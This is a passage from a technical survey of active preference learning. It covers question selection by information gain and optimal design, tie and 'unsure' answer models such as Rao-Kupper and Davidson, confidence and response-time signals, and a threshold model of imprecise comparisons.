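$$h(\bar q) - E_\theta\big[h(q_\theta)\big].$$

The table applies both rules to a robot that thinks two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, are equally likely.

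| Chance of first option under θ₁ | Under θ₂ | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (identical options) | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.50 | 0.03 bits |
| 90% | 10% | 0.50 | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 1 bit |
| 90% | 90% | 0.18 | 0 |

The first four questions score equally well under volume removal. Information gain is zero when the options are identical and highest when the robot can't predict the answer but the person knows it. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car learning how fast to merge, between 20 and 30 mph. Asking whether the person prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph would halve the possibilities if people could answer, but they can't feel the difference.

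In simulations of four tasks, including driving and throwing an object into a basket, the robot learned the true weights faster in every task when questions were chosen by information gain, with or without an "about equal" option. The simulated people made errors according to the same model that the robot used, which favours a rule that relies on this model, so the studies with real people are a useful check. Fifteen people answered questions about the driving and throwing tasks, and 12 watched a physical robot arm. Each person got 15 questions from each rule in random order. They found the questions chosen by information gain easier on all three tasks, and for driving and throwing they could tell the options apart more often. They also preferred the driving and throwing that resulted from those questions.

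Information gain has a natural stopping rule, which is to subtract from each question's gain a penalty for asking it, and stop when the result isn't positive for any question. But choosing each question for its immediate information gain isn't guaranteed to come close to the best sequence of questions. Volume removal has such a guarantee, but only for the amount of probability removed, which doesn't measure learning.

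Both rules depend on a starting belief, which a person can improve by showing the robot what to do. In simulations using volume removal, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons worked as well as 30 comparisons alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for the robot arm. For the arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give, three demonstrations worked less well than one.

### Experimental design

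Statisticians have an older approach that needs no belief. It starts from the Fisher information, a table of d × d numbers that records how precisely the data determine the weights in each direction:

$$H = \sum_s q_s(1-q_s)\,z_s z_s^\top.$$

The approximate standard error of the predicted difference for a pair z is $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$. G-optimal design chooses pairs to minimise the largest of these standard errors. D-optimal design maximises the determinant of H, which minimises the volume of the region in which the true weights probably lie. If 100 comparisons are used to measure two features, each pair varies only one feature, and the values of q(1 − q) are similar, both designs give each feature about 50 comparisons.

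Adding one pair multiplies the determinant by $1 + q(1-q)\,z^\top H^{-1}z$. A D-optimal design that adds pairs one at a time therefore favours a pair whose difference in reward is uncertain and whose answer is hard to predict. When the belief about the difference in reward is narrow, with variance V, the information gain is about 0.72 · q(1 − q) · V bits, so maximising it favours nearly the same pairs.

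A theorem by Jun and colleagues, which Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, use as their starting point, turns the standard error into a guarantee for a single pair. If the design is fixed beforehand and contains m distinct pairs, the predicted difference is off by at most

$$2.4\,\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}\,\sqrt{\ln\frac{2(2+m)}{\delta}}$$

with probability about 1 − δ. With 1,000 distinct pairs and δ = 0.05, this is nearly eight standard errors, compared with two in an ordinary 95% interval. The theorem applies only when there is enough data that no single comparison has much influence. For 1,000 features, the condition requires at least 460 million comparisons. It is best read as an explanation of which pairs matter, and it says little about how many comparisons a real reward model needs.

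### When near-ties are worth asking

The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 when two options are tied, 0.09 when people pick one of them 90% of the time and 0.01 when they pick it 99% of the time. If the options differ equally in their features in both pairs, an answer about a tie gives almost three times as much information as an answer about a 90% pair. Zhao and Jun also recommend near-ties because, if the goal is to predict which option people prefer in every pair, a few answers settle the one-sided pairs and only the near-ties remain in doubt.

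A pair whose answer the system can't predict may still be easy for a person to answer, as Bıyık and colleagues recommend. In the 90%/10% row of the table, the system predicts a 50-50 split because it hasn't learned the weights, but anyone with either set of weights has a clear preference. Early on, many pairs are both informative and easy in this way. Once the system has roughly learned the weights, any pair it still can't predict is probably a near-tie for the person too.

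The features of the two options also have to differ. Identical options have the maximum q(1 − q) of 0.25, but their z is zero, so they add nothing to H. Suppose we want to learn the weight of a single feature, and the true weight is 1. A pair that differs by z adds q(1 − q)z² to the information, which is greatest at z = 2.4, where people pick the better option 92% of the time. A near-tie is useful when large differences cancel out, such as when a short, accurate answer is compared with a long one that contains an error.

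The logistic model allows for people being inconsistent about near-ties, but not for people who stop trying when a choice is hard. Suppose people answer a share c of the tied questions by tossing a coin. The information in an answer about a tie then falls from 0.25 to 0.25(1 − c)². If people never guess on clearer pairs, a tie is still more informative than a 90% pair with the same difference in features when c is below 40%, and more informative than an 80% pair when c is below 20%. Above those levels, the clearer pair is more informative. Settling a particular near-tie still requires asking about it if no other pair bears on it, but with c at 40% this takes 2.8 times as many answers as it would without guessing.

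A bias that raters share, such as a preference for length, also changes the result most easily when two options are nearly tied. But avoiding near-ties doesn't remove the bias, because the fitted weight for length contains the same error whichever pairs the raters compare.

### A guarantee that depends on the gaps

Earlier methods for choosing pairs when learning a reward had guarantees that depended only on the number of features and comparisons. Zhao and Jun give a guarantee that depends on how close the two options in each pair are. They aim to correctly predict the preferred option in every pair in a fixed pool, with probability at least 1 − δ.

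They first work out how to divide the comparisons if the true weights were known. For a pair to be settled, the margin of error on its difference in reward must be smaller than the difference itself. Let λ be the share of comparisons that each pair receives and H(λ) the resulting information per comparison. The best division achieves

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\;\max_{z}\;\frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1}z}{(z^\top\theta)^2}.$$

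G-optimal design has almost the same formula without the denominator, so it keeps reducing the error on pairs already settled. Since the weights are unknown, the actual algorithm works in rounds. In each round, it estimates the weights, removes the pairs whose preferred option is clear, computes a new division for the rest, and halves the difference it tries to detect.

The number of comparisons is of order ρ* times logarithmic factors, plus terms that depend on the smallest gap only through a logarithm. No reliable algorithm can do much better on the main term, as long as the rewards don't differ too widely. If the rewards in every pair differ by at most 1, the lower bound is at least 1.6 ρ* ln(1/(2.4δ)), but if they can differ by 4, the factor of 1.6 drops to 0.14.

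Zhao and Jun illustrate the saving with d features, each tested by its own pair. Every weight is 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. A G-optimal method that picks the least certain pair each time spreads its comparisons almost evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² of them. Their simpler, greedy algorithm needs only on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 features and ε = 0.1, the two methods need 10,000 and 200 comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms. The saving arises for the same reason as in active ranking.

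The greedy algorithm asks about the pair with the largest value of

$$D(z) - |z^\top\hat\theta|,$$

where D(z) is the current margin of error. For example, a pair with an estimated difference of 2 and a margin of 1.5 scores −0.5 and is settled. A pair with an estimate of 0.2 and a margin of 0.6 scores 0.4, so the algorithm asks about that one. A rule that looked only at the margin would pick the settled pair.

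In practice the guarantee requires many comparisons. The algorithm begins with a warm-up phase and ends by repeating every question from the main rounds, because the theorem on margins of error holds only if earlier answers didn't influence the choice of pairs. It also never finishes if one pair in the pool is exactly tied. Zhao and Jun tested a practical version on artificial data with 100 pairs and 15 features, using 75 comparisons for the warm-up, whereas the warm-up in the theorem would require about six million at δ = 0.05.

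That test had 60 easy pairs, with differences in reward of 0.61 to 1, and 40 hard ones, with differences of 0.045 to 0.09. It compared the new method with random choice, G- and D-optimal methods, uncertainty sampling (which picks the pair with the smallest estimated difference) and selective sampling (which takes the first pair that is still in doubt). With about 10,000 comparisons, and again with 20,000, the new method settled the largest share of pairs, judged by an approximate margin of error. Uncertainty sampling did far worse than the rest because it kept picking the hard pairs, which all differed in much the same features and gave little information about other features. Choosing only near-ties therefore works poorly when those pairs leave some features uncovered.

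The greedy algorithm also did better than the same five alternatives at predicting choices in HH-RLHF. Both tests fixed the number of comparisons, so neither measured how many the algorithm saves.

### Neural reward models

Calculating information gain requires averaging over many plausible reward functions. This is easy when the reward function has a few weights, but a neural network has thousands or billions, and tracking the uncertainty in all of them takes too much computation. A common substitute is to train several networks from different starting points and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) instead let the network's weights vary in only a few directions.

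Their method works as follows:

1. Train the network briefly on eight labelled pairs and save 200 snapshots of its weights along the way.
2. Find the 200 directions in which the snapshots vary most. From then on, describe any version of the network by its position along these directions.
3. Keep a bell-shaped belief over the 200 positions. Draw 100 networks from it, compute the information gain for the candidate pairs and ask about the best one.
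4. Update the belief from the new answer alone, using an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. Then return to step 3.

The belief needs a table of 200 × 200 numbers. A table for the whole network, which has two layers of 64 units, would have at least 4,096 rows and columns.

Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 simulated control tasks, which involved running robots, mazes and a robot hand twirling a pen. Each method made 60 queries about pairs of short recordings, and a program answered roughly 5 to 15% of them incorrectly. The competing methods were an ensemble of five networks, dropout (which switches off random parts of one network), the Laplace approximation (which fits a bell curve around the best weights) and a sampling method for the network's last layer. The score measures how well each method predicted the answers for unseen pairs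 over the course of the 60 queries.

| Method | Gain in score from choosing pairs instead of drawing them at random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace filter | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | < 0.001 |

With chosen pairs, the subspace filter clearly beat the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation, and roughly matched last-layer sampling. It took 12 minutes, compared with 780 for last-layer sampling, partly because it didn't retrain on old answers. But the table shows that little of its advantage came from choosing pairs. It beat the ensemble by 0.05 and gained only 0.01 from choosing pairs, so even with random pairs it would have beaten the ensemble with chosen ones. Choosing pairs did help the ensemble a good deal.

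Choosing pairs didn't help any method when the answers came from a crowd of real people. Zhou and Biyik suggest that this is because the crowd's preferences differed, while their method assumes a single set of preferences. This fits the argument about near-ties, since a pair that people disagree on looks uncertain to the system, and more answers don't settle it. Better predictions also didn't lead to better behaviour in the simulated tasks, where all the methods learned rewards that produced controllers of similar quality.

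### Learning a classifier from comparisons

Some systems sort items into two classes, such as patients who need treatment and patients who don't. Labelling a patient directly may require an invasive test, but a doctor can often tell at a glance which of two patients is sicker. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Noise-Tolerant Interactive Learning Using Pairwise Comparisons*, study how far comparisons can replace labels.

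Comparisons alone can never classify patients as ill or healthy, because they rank patients without showing where illness begins. Once the patients are ranked, a binary search can find that threshold with few labels. Suppose there are 10,000 patients and the system may misclassify 2% of them. Xu and colleagues' algorithm ranks the patients with quicksort and divides the list into 100 groups of 100. It then tests a random sample from the middle group, takes the majority result, and continues in the half of the list where the threshold must be. If each sample has 15 patients, about seven steps and 105 tests are enough.

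However, sorting 10,000 patients takes about 156,000 comparisons, or 16 for every test avoided. To reduce this, the full method sorts only the items on which the remaining candidate classifiers disagree. For classifiers that draw a flat boundary through a space with d features, and for well-behaved data, the method needs a number of labels that doesn't grow with d, while methods that use only labels need at least on the order of d. The total number of labels and comparisons is still on the order of d, so the saving is large only when a comparison takes much less time or money than a label.

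The method also tolerates very few wrong comparisons. Let ν be the chance that two randomly drawn items belong to different classes and the comparison between them is wrong. To reach a classification error of ε, the algorithm needs ν to be at most of order ε²δ. Even ignoring δ and constants, an error of 1% allows only about one such mistake in 10,000 random pairs.

The square arises, for example, when comparisons reverse the order of the healthy patients closest to the threshold and the ill patients just on the other side. If each group is a share ε of all patients, only the comparisons between the two groups are wrong, which is a share of order ε² of all pairs. Yet the system misclassifies at least a share ε of the patients wherever it puts the threshold. Xu and colleagues prove that an error of √ν is unavoidable in the worst case if the system uses labels only to find the threshold. If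 the classes are equally large and 16% of comparisons between them are wrong, ν is 0.08 and the guaranteed error is 28%, which is of little use for a medical decision.

Independent errors spread across the whole list would do less damage than this, because they rarely reverse two whole groups. But human judges could plausibly produce the harmful pattern, since patients near the threshold are hard to tell apart and a shared misconception could reverse many of them at once. More labels near the threshold could reveal the reversal, but collecting them would undo part of the saving.

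## What is gained by letting people say they are unsure?

Suppose a robot is learning how much better a person finds one route than another. It has eight equally likely hypotheses for the difference in score: −3.5, −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The person can't feel a difference smaller than the indifference width ε, which is 1 here. Under two of the hypotheses, −0.5 and 0.5, the person has no preference and, if forced to choose, picks either route with equal probability.

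A forced answer is worth 0.75 bits here. The two answers are equally likely, which would make an answer worth a full bit, but a quarter of the time it is only a coin toss. If the person can also say "unsure", the three answers have probabilities of 3/8, 3/8 and 2/8, and each hypothesis determines the answer completely. An answer is then worth

$$2\cdot\tfrac{3}{8}\log_2\tfrac{8}{3}+\tfrac{1}{4}\log_2 4\approx 1.56 \text{ bits}.$$

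The extra 0.81 bits come from learning whether the person has a preference at all. This gain is a full bit when half the hypotheses fall inside the indifference band, and zero when none or all of them do. Even a person who always knew the better route would provide only 1 bit by naming it, because that answer doesn't distinguish a small difference from a large one.

The example is a favourable one. The robot knows the width, the band has sharp edges, and forced answers inside it contain no information.

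### Learning from indifference

Holladay, Javdani and colleagues (2016), in *Active Comparison Based Learning Incorporating User Uncertainty and Noise*, present an algorithm for robots that drops the first two of these assumptions. They call it CLAUS, for Comparison Learning Algorithm for Uncertain Situations. It learns a cost function, in which low values are good. Each hypothesis h pairs a possible cost function $c_h$ with a possible indifference width $\varepsilon_h$. For two options x and y, the answers have these weights:

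$$\begin{aligned}
x:&\quad e^{-\gamma\,(c_h(x)-c_h(y))}\\
y:&\quad e^{-\gamma\,(c_h(y)-c_h(x))}\\
\text{unsure}:&\quad e^{-(c_h(x)-c_h(y))^2/\varepsilon_h^2}
\end{aligned}$$

The probability of each answer is its weight divided by the sum of the three weights. The constant γ sets how reliably people pick the lower-cost option. With γ = 1 and a cost difference of 1, a person with a width of 1 says "unsure" 11% of the time, and a person with a width of 2 does so 20% of the time. At a cost difference of 2, these rates fall to 0.2% and 5%.

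An "unsure" answer is therefore strong evidence for hypotheses that give the two options nearly equal costs. With a width of 1, it is about 140 times as likely at an exact tie as at a difference of 2. However, the weight of "unsure" is never more than 1, and the weights of the other two answers always add up to at least 2, so the formula predicts that people say "unsure" at most a third of the time, even about two identical options. The formula would therefore be a poor fit for someone who says "unsure" at every tie.

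CLAUS chooses questions that separate cost functions and ignores differences in width, since the robot will act on the cost function alone. Holladay and colleagues illustrate this with four cost functions and three widths, which make 12 hypotheses and 66 pairs. CLAUS leaves out the 12 pairs that differ only in width and works with the other 54. It weights each pair by the product of how well its two hypotheses explain the answers so far, then asks the question that should remove the most total weight.

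For example, this avoids asking about two routes whose costs differ by 1.5 under all four cost functions. The answer would help show whether the person's width is above or below 1.5, so a rule that counted all information equally might select the question. But the answer would teach the robot nothing about which routes the person likes.

For the user study, Holladay and colleagues needed a task with a known cost function, so they asked people which of two lines was longer. They compared a forced choice between left and right with a version that added a third button, for which they considered two labels, "about equal" and "I am not sure". They hypothesized that the label would affect how well people did, and that the third option would reduce the number of questions without reducing accuracy.

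The study suggested that CLAUS needed fewer questions than algorithms that force a choice, at nearly the same accuracy. Holladay and colleagues report this in their abstract without figures, so it supports the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size. Comparing lines is also easy, because people can see at a glance that two lines are about equally long and everyone agrees on what "longer" means. Neither is true of comparing two chatbot answers.

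### Answers that are never wrong

A stronger assumption is that people answer only when they are sure, and that those answers are always right. Kazemi, Chen and colleagues (2018) study this case in *Comparison Based Learning from Weak Oracles*, where an "oracle" is whoever answers the questions. They object to the usual remedy of repeating each question and taking the majority answer. A film recommendation service, for instance, can ask only one person about that person's taste. Some questions are also hard even for experts, and repetition multiplies the cost.

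In this setting, the person has a target in mind, such as a favourite film, and says which of two other films is closer to it. If one film is more than α times as far from the target as the other, the person names the closer one. Otherwise, the person either names the closer one or says "?". With α = 2, the person always names the closer film when the distances are 3 and 7, but may say "?" when they are 3 and 5.

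A "?" means that the distances are within a factor of α. An answer shows only which film is closer, since the person may have answered despite a near-tie. Answering some near-ties therefore reduces the information the system gets. In the example with eight hypotheses, a person who resolves half the near-ties correctly and skips the rest gives 1.17 bits per response, compared with 1.56 from someone who skips them all.

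Because answers are never wrong, the system can permanently discard every film that contradicts one. The simplest strategy is to ask the question whose worst-case answer, out of three possible answers, leaves the least total probability on the remaining films. Kazemi and colleagues note that this works well in practice, but its computing time grows with the cube of the number of films, and the number of questions it needs is hard to bound. They therefore design two faster algorithms and prove that these find the target in a number of questions close to the entropy of demand. For 1,000 films, that entropy is about 10 bits if all are equally popular, and about 6 if one film accounts for half the demand and the rest share the other half equally.

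How close the algorithms come depends on how the films are spread out. The proofs require that doubling the radius around any film multiplies the demand within that radius by at most a constant factor (about 4 for points spread evenly over a plane). The first algorithm also requires the distance between any two films. The second requires only an answer to which of two films is closer to a third, and only when one is closer by a factor of α.

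The scheme fails if a confident answer is wrong, because the mistake permanently discards the target. If 5% of confident answers are wrong, a search with ten confident answers loses the target 40% of the time. The real error rate is probably higher, since about a quarter of the "much better" judgments in the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did not recur. A system can guard against such mistakes by lowering the probability of contradicted hypotheses instead of deleting them, as CLAUS does, but then the guarantee for error-free answers no longer applies.

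### Two theories of ties

Statisticians had added a third answer to comparison models long before this. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces the idea to Glenn and David, who gave Thurstone's model a threshold in 1960. Rao and Kupper did the same for Bradley-Terry in 1967. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) states their formulas, which in terms of latent scores become

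$$P(i)=\sigma(w_i-w_j-\varepsilon),\qquad P(j)=\sigma(w_j-w_i-\varepsilon),$$

with "equal" taking up the remaining probability. The perceived difference fluctuates, and the person names a winner only when it exceeds ε. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024), which adopts tie models because ties are frequent when people compare chatbots, interprets the threshold as the point below which the judge can't tell the two apart.

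Davidson's model of 1970 starts from a different idea. It gives i, j and "equal" the weights

$$e^{w_i},\qquad e^{w_j},\qquad \nu\,e^{(w_i+w_j)/2},$$

where ν sets how common ties are. As *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains, this keeps Luce's choice axiom, under which the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer. Rao and Kupper's model violates the axiom.

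The table uses ε = 1 and ν = 1.72 so that both models predict the same share of "equal" answers when the score gap is zero. The last three columns show how much information an answer gives about the score gap, on the same scale as q(1 − q) in the previous section.

| Score gap | "Equal", Rao-Kupper | "Equal", Davidson | Information, forced choice | Information, Rao-Kupper | Information, Davidson |
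|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 46% | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 38% | 43% | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 22% | 36% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 10% | 27% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

If people behave as Rao and Kupper assume, the third option helps at every gap in the table. The proportional gain is largest on clear pairs, where the absence of "equal" answers shows that the gap is large. If people behave as Davidson assumes, the option nearly halves the information about a close pair, because people who lean slightly one way reveal it when forced to choose but not when they answer "equal". Even in Rao and Kupper's model, too wide a band reduces the information about close pairs. At ε = 2, an answer about an exact tie gives only 0.18 units of information.

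So the large gain in the opening example depends on forced answers to near-ties being completely random. One could test this by asking people who say "equal" to choose anyway. If their choices still favour one item, allowing "equal" as an answer loses useful information.

The two models also have different implications for handling ties already in a dataset. In Davidson's model, the people who do choose split exactly as Bradley-Terry predicts, so dropping the ties only reduces the amount of data. In Rao and Kupper's model, dropping them exaggerates the differences, and a true gap of 1 comes out as 1.43. Another common shortcut, counting a tie as half a win for each side, shrinks the same gap to 0.80 under Rao and Kupper's model and 0.54 under Davidson's.

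### The "about equal" button in robot learning

Bıyık and colleagues modeled the "about equal" option with Rao and Kupper's formula, under another name, in their simulations with robots. They set ε = 1 throughout and repeated each simulation 100 times. Offering the option consistently reduced the number of wrong answers.

Part of this result follows from the formula that generated the answers. At a score gap of 1, a simulated person forced to choose picks the worse option 27% of the time. When "about equal" is also allowed, the same person picks the worse option 12% of the time and "about equal" 38% of the time. The simulation shows that the robot can make good use of such answers, but not that real people would give them. In the studies that compared the two rules for choosing questions, participants had only the two ordinary options.

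The "unsure" option also repairs volume removal, which could end up asking about two identical movements. With three answers instead of two, the highest possible score rises from 0.50 to 0.67, which requires all three answers to be equally likely. For an identical pair, the answers have probabilities of 27%, 27% and 46%, giving a score of 0.64. This useless question no longer scores highest, but it comes very close, which may be why volume removal improved a great deal with the option but still learned more slowly than information gain.

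### Ties in reward models

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* puts both tie models into DPO. Let d be the difference in reward that the language model currently implies for a pair of answers. For Rao and Kupper's version, the loss on a pair with a clear winner is

$$-\log\sigma(d-\varepsilon),$$

and on a tied pair it is

$$-\log\Big[(e^{2\varepsilon}-1)\,\sigma(d-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-d-\varepsilon)\Big].$$

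The first loss is the ordinary DPO loss shifted by ε, so a clear winner needs a larger margin to reach the same loss. At ε = 1, a margin of 1 gives a loss of 0.69 instead of 0.31. The second loss is smallest when d is zero, so it pulls the two rewards together. At the same ε, it rises from 0.77 at d = 0 to 1.51 at d = 2. Without a tie model, developers can label a tie as half a win for each side. This also favours equal rewards, but its gradient at d = 2 is only about half as large.

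*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports that modelling ties improved preference learning in its experiments. The main limitation it reports is the lack of any dataset with ties marked by human annotators, because such data is expensive and slow to collect. The improvement is therefore weak evidence about real annotators, who may press "equal" for reasons that no tie model includes.

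More recent work still simulates the answers. In *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), a program compares two recorded stretches of behaviour by their total reward. It discards the pair if neither stretch reaches a minimum reward, and it gives the label 0.5 if the two rewards are close. Otherwise it draws a winner from a logistic curve. Finally, it flips some of the definite labels at random. This tests whether a learning method still works under several kinds of noise at once, but none of the simulated errors come from boredom, as a person's might.

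### "Equal" and "I cannot tell"

That program distinguishes two responses that a single "unsure" button would merge. A person might judge two slogans equally good, which is evidence that their scores are close. A person without medical training who compares two answers about drug doses might have no idea which is right, even though one could be dangerous. The second response reflects the person's lack of knowledge and gives almost no evidence about the gap between the answers' scores.

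Suppose 30% of annotators can recognise the dangerous answer and always reject it, while the other 70% can't tell and press "about equal". If each "about equal" counts as half a win, the safe answer gets 65% of the vote and a Bradley-Terry score only 0.62 higher, even though everyone who could judge the pair preferred it. The right treatment is to leave out the answers from people who can't tell and, if possible, send the pair to an expert. Leaving out "about equal" answers can be a mistake when they report true ties, as the calculation for Rao and Kupper's model showed.

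The button's label affects what an answer means. A person who presses "About equal" is probably judging the items, but "I am not sure" could mean either that the items seem equal or that the person can't judge them. Two separate buttons would resolve the ambiguity if people used them as intended, which would also need to be checked.

### Saving effort and using the option differently

Even if annotators sometimes press "unsure" to avoid thinking, the option can still yield more information than a forced choice. If a person in the opening example presses it on 30% of the pairs where they have a clear preference, an answer gives 0.86 bits, compared with 0.75 from a forced choice made with honest effort. The advantage disappears when that share reaches about 38%. People who skip pairs to save effort are also unlikely to work hard when forced to choose. If they would choose at random on the same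 30%, a forced answer gives only 0.29 bits.

This defence works only if the system accounts for the habit. At s = 30%, 47% of all "unsure" answers come from people with a clear preference. A system that treated every "unsure" as a near-tie would be wrong almost half the time, and it would push together the scores of items that are far apart. Mixing in pairs with an obvious answer would expose the habit, because a person who skips 30% of clear pairs has only a 3% chance of answering all ten if shown ten of them.

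Honest people may also differ in how strong a preference they need before they choose. Suppose the person's width in the example is either 1 or 2, and the robot doesn't know which. An answer then provides 1.33 bits with the third option and 0.55 bits without it. Not knowing the width loses some information, but far less than the third option adds. CLAUS handles this uncertainty by including the width in each hypothesis. Bıyık and colleagues describe a version of their method that treats the width as unknown and different for each user, and they say that the extra parameter causes no trouble in practice.

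These calculations assume that each person always applies the same width. If an annotator needs a larger difference before choosing late in the day, or on a topic they dislike, the width varies from question to question and becomes harder to separate from the scores. None of the studies described here measured how often people say they are unsure to save effort, so that objection is still unanswered for paid annotation.

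### Asking how confident people are

People can also report uncertainty alongside a choice instead of in place of one. In *Towards Uncertainty Unification*, Peng, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2025) ask people to choose and to say whether they are very confident, confident, uncertain or very uncertain. In their example, a robot carrying coffee across a table risks spilling it on a keyboard if it takes one path and on headphones if it takes the other. The owner hesitantly prefers the path over the headphones. A robot that records only the choice may treat that path as acceptable.

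They model the chance of choosing the first option, at confidence level l, as

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{u_l}\right),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards and $u_l$ is larger for less confident answers. For a reward difference of 1, the chance is almost 100% at u = 0.1 and 63% at u = 3. The robot combines this with a Gaussian process, a flexible model that starts by treating all rewards as equal and moves away from this only as the answers require. Peng and colleagues choose the four values of u so that a single answer moves the two rewards apart by the full amount, two thirds of it, one third of it or almost nothing.

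They also give confident answers more weight in the robot's estimate of its own uncertainty. This uncertainty shrinks further near options that people answered confidently about, so the robot is less likely to ask about that area again. They set the size of this adjustment by trial and error.

To address the complaint that people use confidence scales differently, the system first calibrates the scale for each user. It shows pairs of options with known rewards, tells the user to treat these rewards as their own, and asks how confident they would be. If the rewards run from 0 to 10 and a user says "confident" for pairs that differ by 6 on average, the system sets that user's "confident" to 60% of the full amount instead of two thirds. However, the confidence users state about given numbers may differ from the confidence they feel about real options.

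Peng and colleagues report significantly higher accuracy than three other methods on three simulated tasks, and better ratings from users. But their formula treats a "very uncertain" choice as weak evidence for the chosen option rather than as a tie, so it never counts against a large difference. If ten earlier answers had suggested that one path was far better, a hesitant eleventh would barely change the estimate, whereas an "about equal" answer in Rao and Kupper's model would pull the two rewards together. Discounting hesitant answers is safer when the person can't judge, but it loses some information when they hesitate because the options are close.

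### Asking which item is harder to judge

Comparisons of uncertainty can also replace labels. In the medical example from the last section, Xu and colleagues' method needed some direct tests to find the threshold where illness begins. *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (Cui and Sato, 2020) removes the need for these tests by also asking which of two patients is harder to classify. The method assumes that the hardest cases are closest to the threshold.

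Their algorithm works in three steps:

1. Find the t patients who are hardest to classify. Split all the patients into t groups and run a knockout tournament in each, with the harder case winning. Take the hardest of the t winners, rerun the tournament in that winner's group without them, and repeat until there are t patients.
2. Compare every other patient with these t, asking who is sicker, and classify by majority vote.
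3. Classify the t patients themselves at random, since they are few.

The number t depends on how often people misjudge who is sicker. Cui and Sato calculate that t = 35 is enough for error rates up to 40%, and the same formula gives t = 3 at 16%. For 10,000 patients and an error rate of 16%, the tournaments take about 17,000 comparisons if each happens once, and the voting takes about 30,000. Quicksort took 156,000 comparisons, plus about 105 invasive tests. But at an error rate of 40%, the voting alone takes about 350,000 comparisons, so the method saves comparisons only when people are fairly reliable.

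Majority voting is also only modestly accurate. If errors are independent, a majority vote of three answers is wrong 7% of the time when each answer has a 16% chance of error, and a majority vote of 35 is wrong 11% of the time when that chance is 40%. Cui and Sato's theorem allows for a repeated vote in every tournament match, but they found that a single comparison per match worked well in practice.

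The weak point is the assumption about hard cases, which does not distinguish a close call from missing information. A doctor may be unsure about a patient whose file is incomplete even though the patient is very ill. If such patients end up among the t, they make a poor threshold, and the error affects everyone compared with them.

### Response time as a sign of strength

Every annotator already gives one more signal without being asked, the time taken to answer. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for the two options accumulates in the mind until it reaches a boundary on one side or the other. The evidence drifts towards the better option at an average speed μ equal to the difference in reward, with random noise on top. If the boundaries are at a distance a on each side, then

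$$P(\text{first})=\sigma(2a\mu),\qquad E[\text{time}]=\frac{a}{\mu}\tanh(a\mu).$$

With a = ½, the first formula is exactly Bradley-Terry. The second adds information that choices lack, especially on clear pairs.

| Difference in reward | Share who pick the better option | Average time (tie = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100 |
| 2 | 88% | 76 |
| 4 | 98% | 48 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 33 |
| 9 | 99.99% | 22 |

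It would take thousands of answers to tell a reward difference of 6 from one of 9 using choices alone, but the average decision time is a third shorter for the larger difference. If a choice of the first option counts as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, the average choice divided by the average time is μ/a, which is proportional to the difference in reward however one-sided the pair is. Decision times can therefore help show how large a difference is when choices are nearly unanimous, provided that people decide faster when an improvement is more valuable. This may not always hold, because people probably notice a spelling error quickly too, although it matters little.

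A single decision time is weak evidence of how close a pair is. At an exact tie, the standard deviation of the decision time is 82% of its average, so one quick answer could easily come from a close pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) therefore uses times only as a signal of how strong a preference is, and doesn't try to estimate their full distribution. It argues that knowing the strength of preferences, as well as their order, helps a reward model to generalise.

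The measured time also includes the time it takes to take in the question. For two lines on a screen, this is short and roughly constant, so researchers can subtract it. But reading two 400-word chatbot answers at 240 words a minute takes more than three minutes, while the decision itself may take seconds. Differences in length and reading speed could then hide the signal completely. An annotator who clicks without reading would also appear to have very strong preferences.

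## What if every close call can be decided by an adversary?

An annotator who has no "unsure" button must pick one of two answers even when they are almost equally good. The models described so far treat such a pick as partly random. But a taste for long answers could decide every close pair in the same direction, and nobody may know that the taste exists. The threshold model therefore assumes nothing about close calls. It measures latent scores in units that make the threshold 1, so that the answer to a comparison of i and j is

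$$C(i,j)=\begin{cases}\text{the item with the higher score} & \text{if } |w_i-w_j|>1,\\ i \text{ or } j,\text{ as an adversary chooses} & \text{if } |w_i-w_j|\le 1.\end{cases}$$

The adversary represents the worst case, so a method that succeeds against it also succeeds when close calls depend on chance, mood or bias.

*Sorting and Selection with Imprecise Comparisons* (Ajtai, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) bases its model on the just noticeable difference, which psychologists have studied since the nineteenth century. By the Weber-Fechner law, people notice a difference between two stimuli only when it exceeds a certain percentage. If the threshold for weights is 5%, people can feel 6 grams added to 100 grams, but they need more than 50 grams added to a kilogram. On a logarithmic scale, the threshold is ln 1.05 for both light and heavy objects, and this becomes the unit.

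The model also covers any bias that shifts the perceived difference by at most 1. If an answer's length raises its apparent quality by at most 1, this can reverse the result only for pairs whose true scores are within 1 of each other, and the model already allows any result for those. The same is true of a bias towards the first position or a misunderstanding that every annotator shares. The methods below can be used without knowing which bias is present or how large the threshold is.

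### Why "within 2" is the best possible promise

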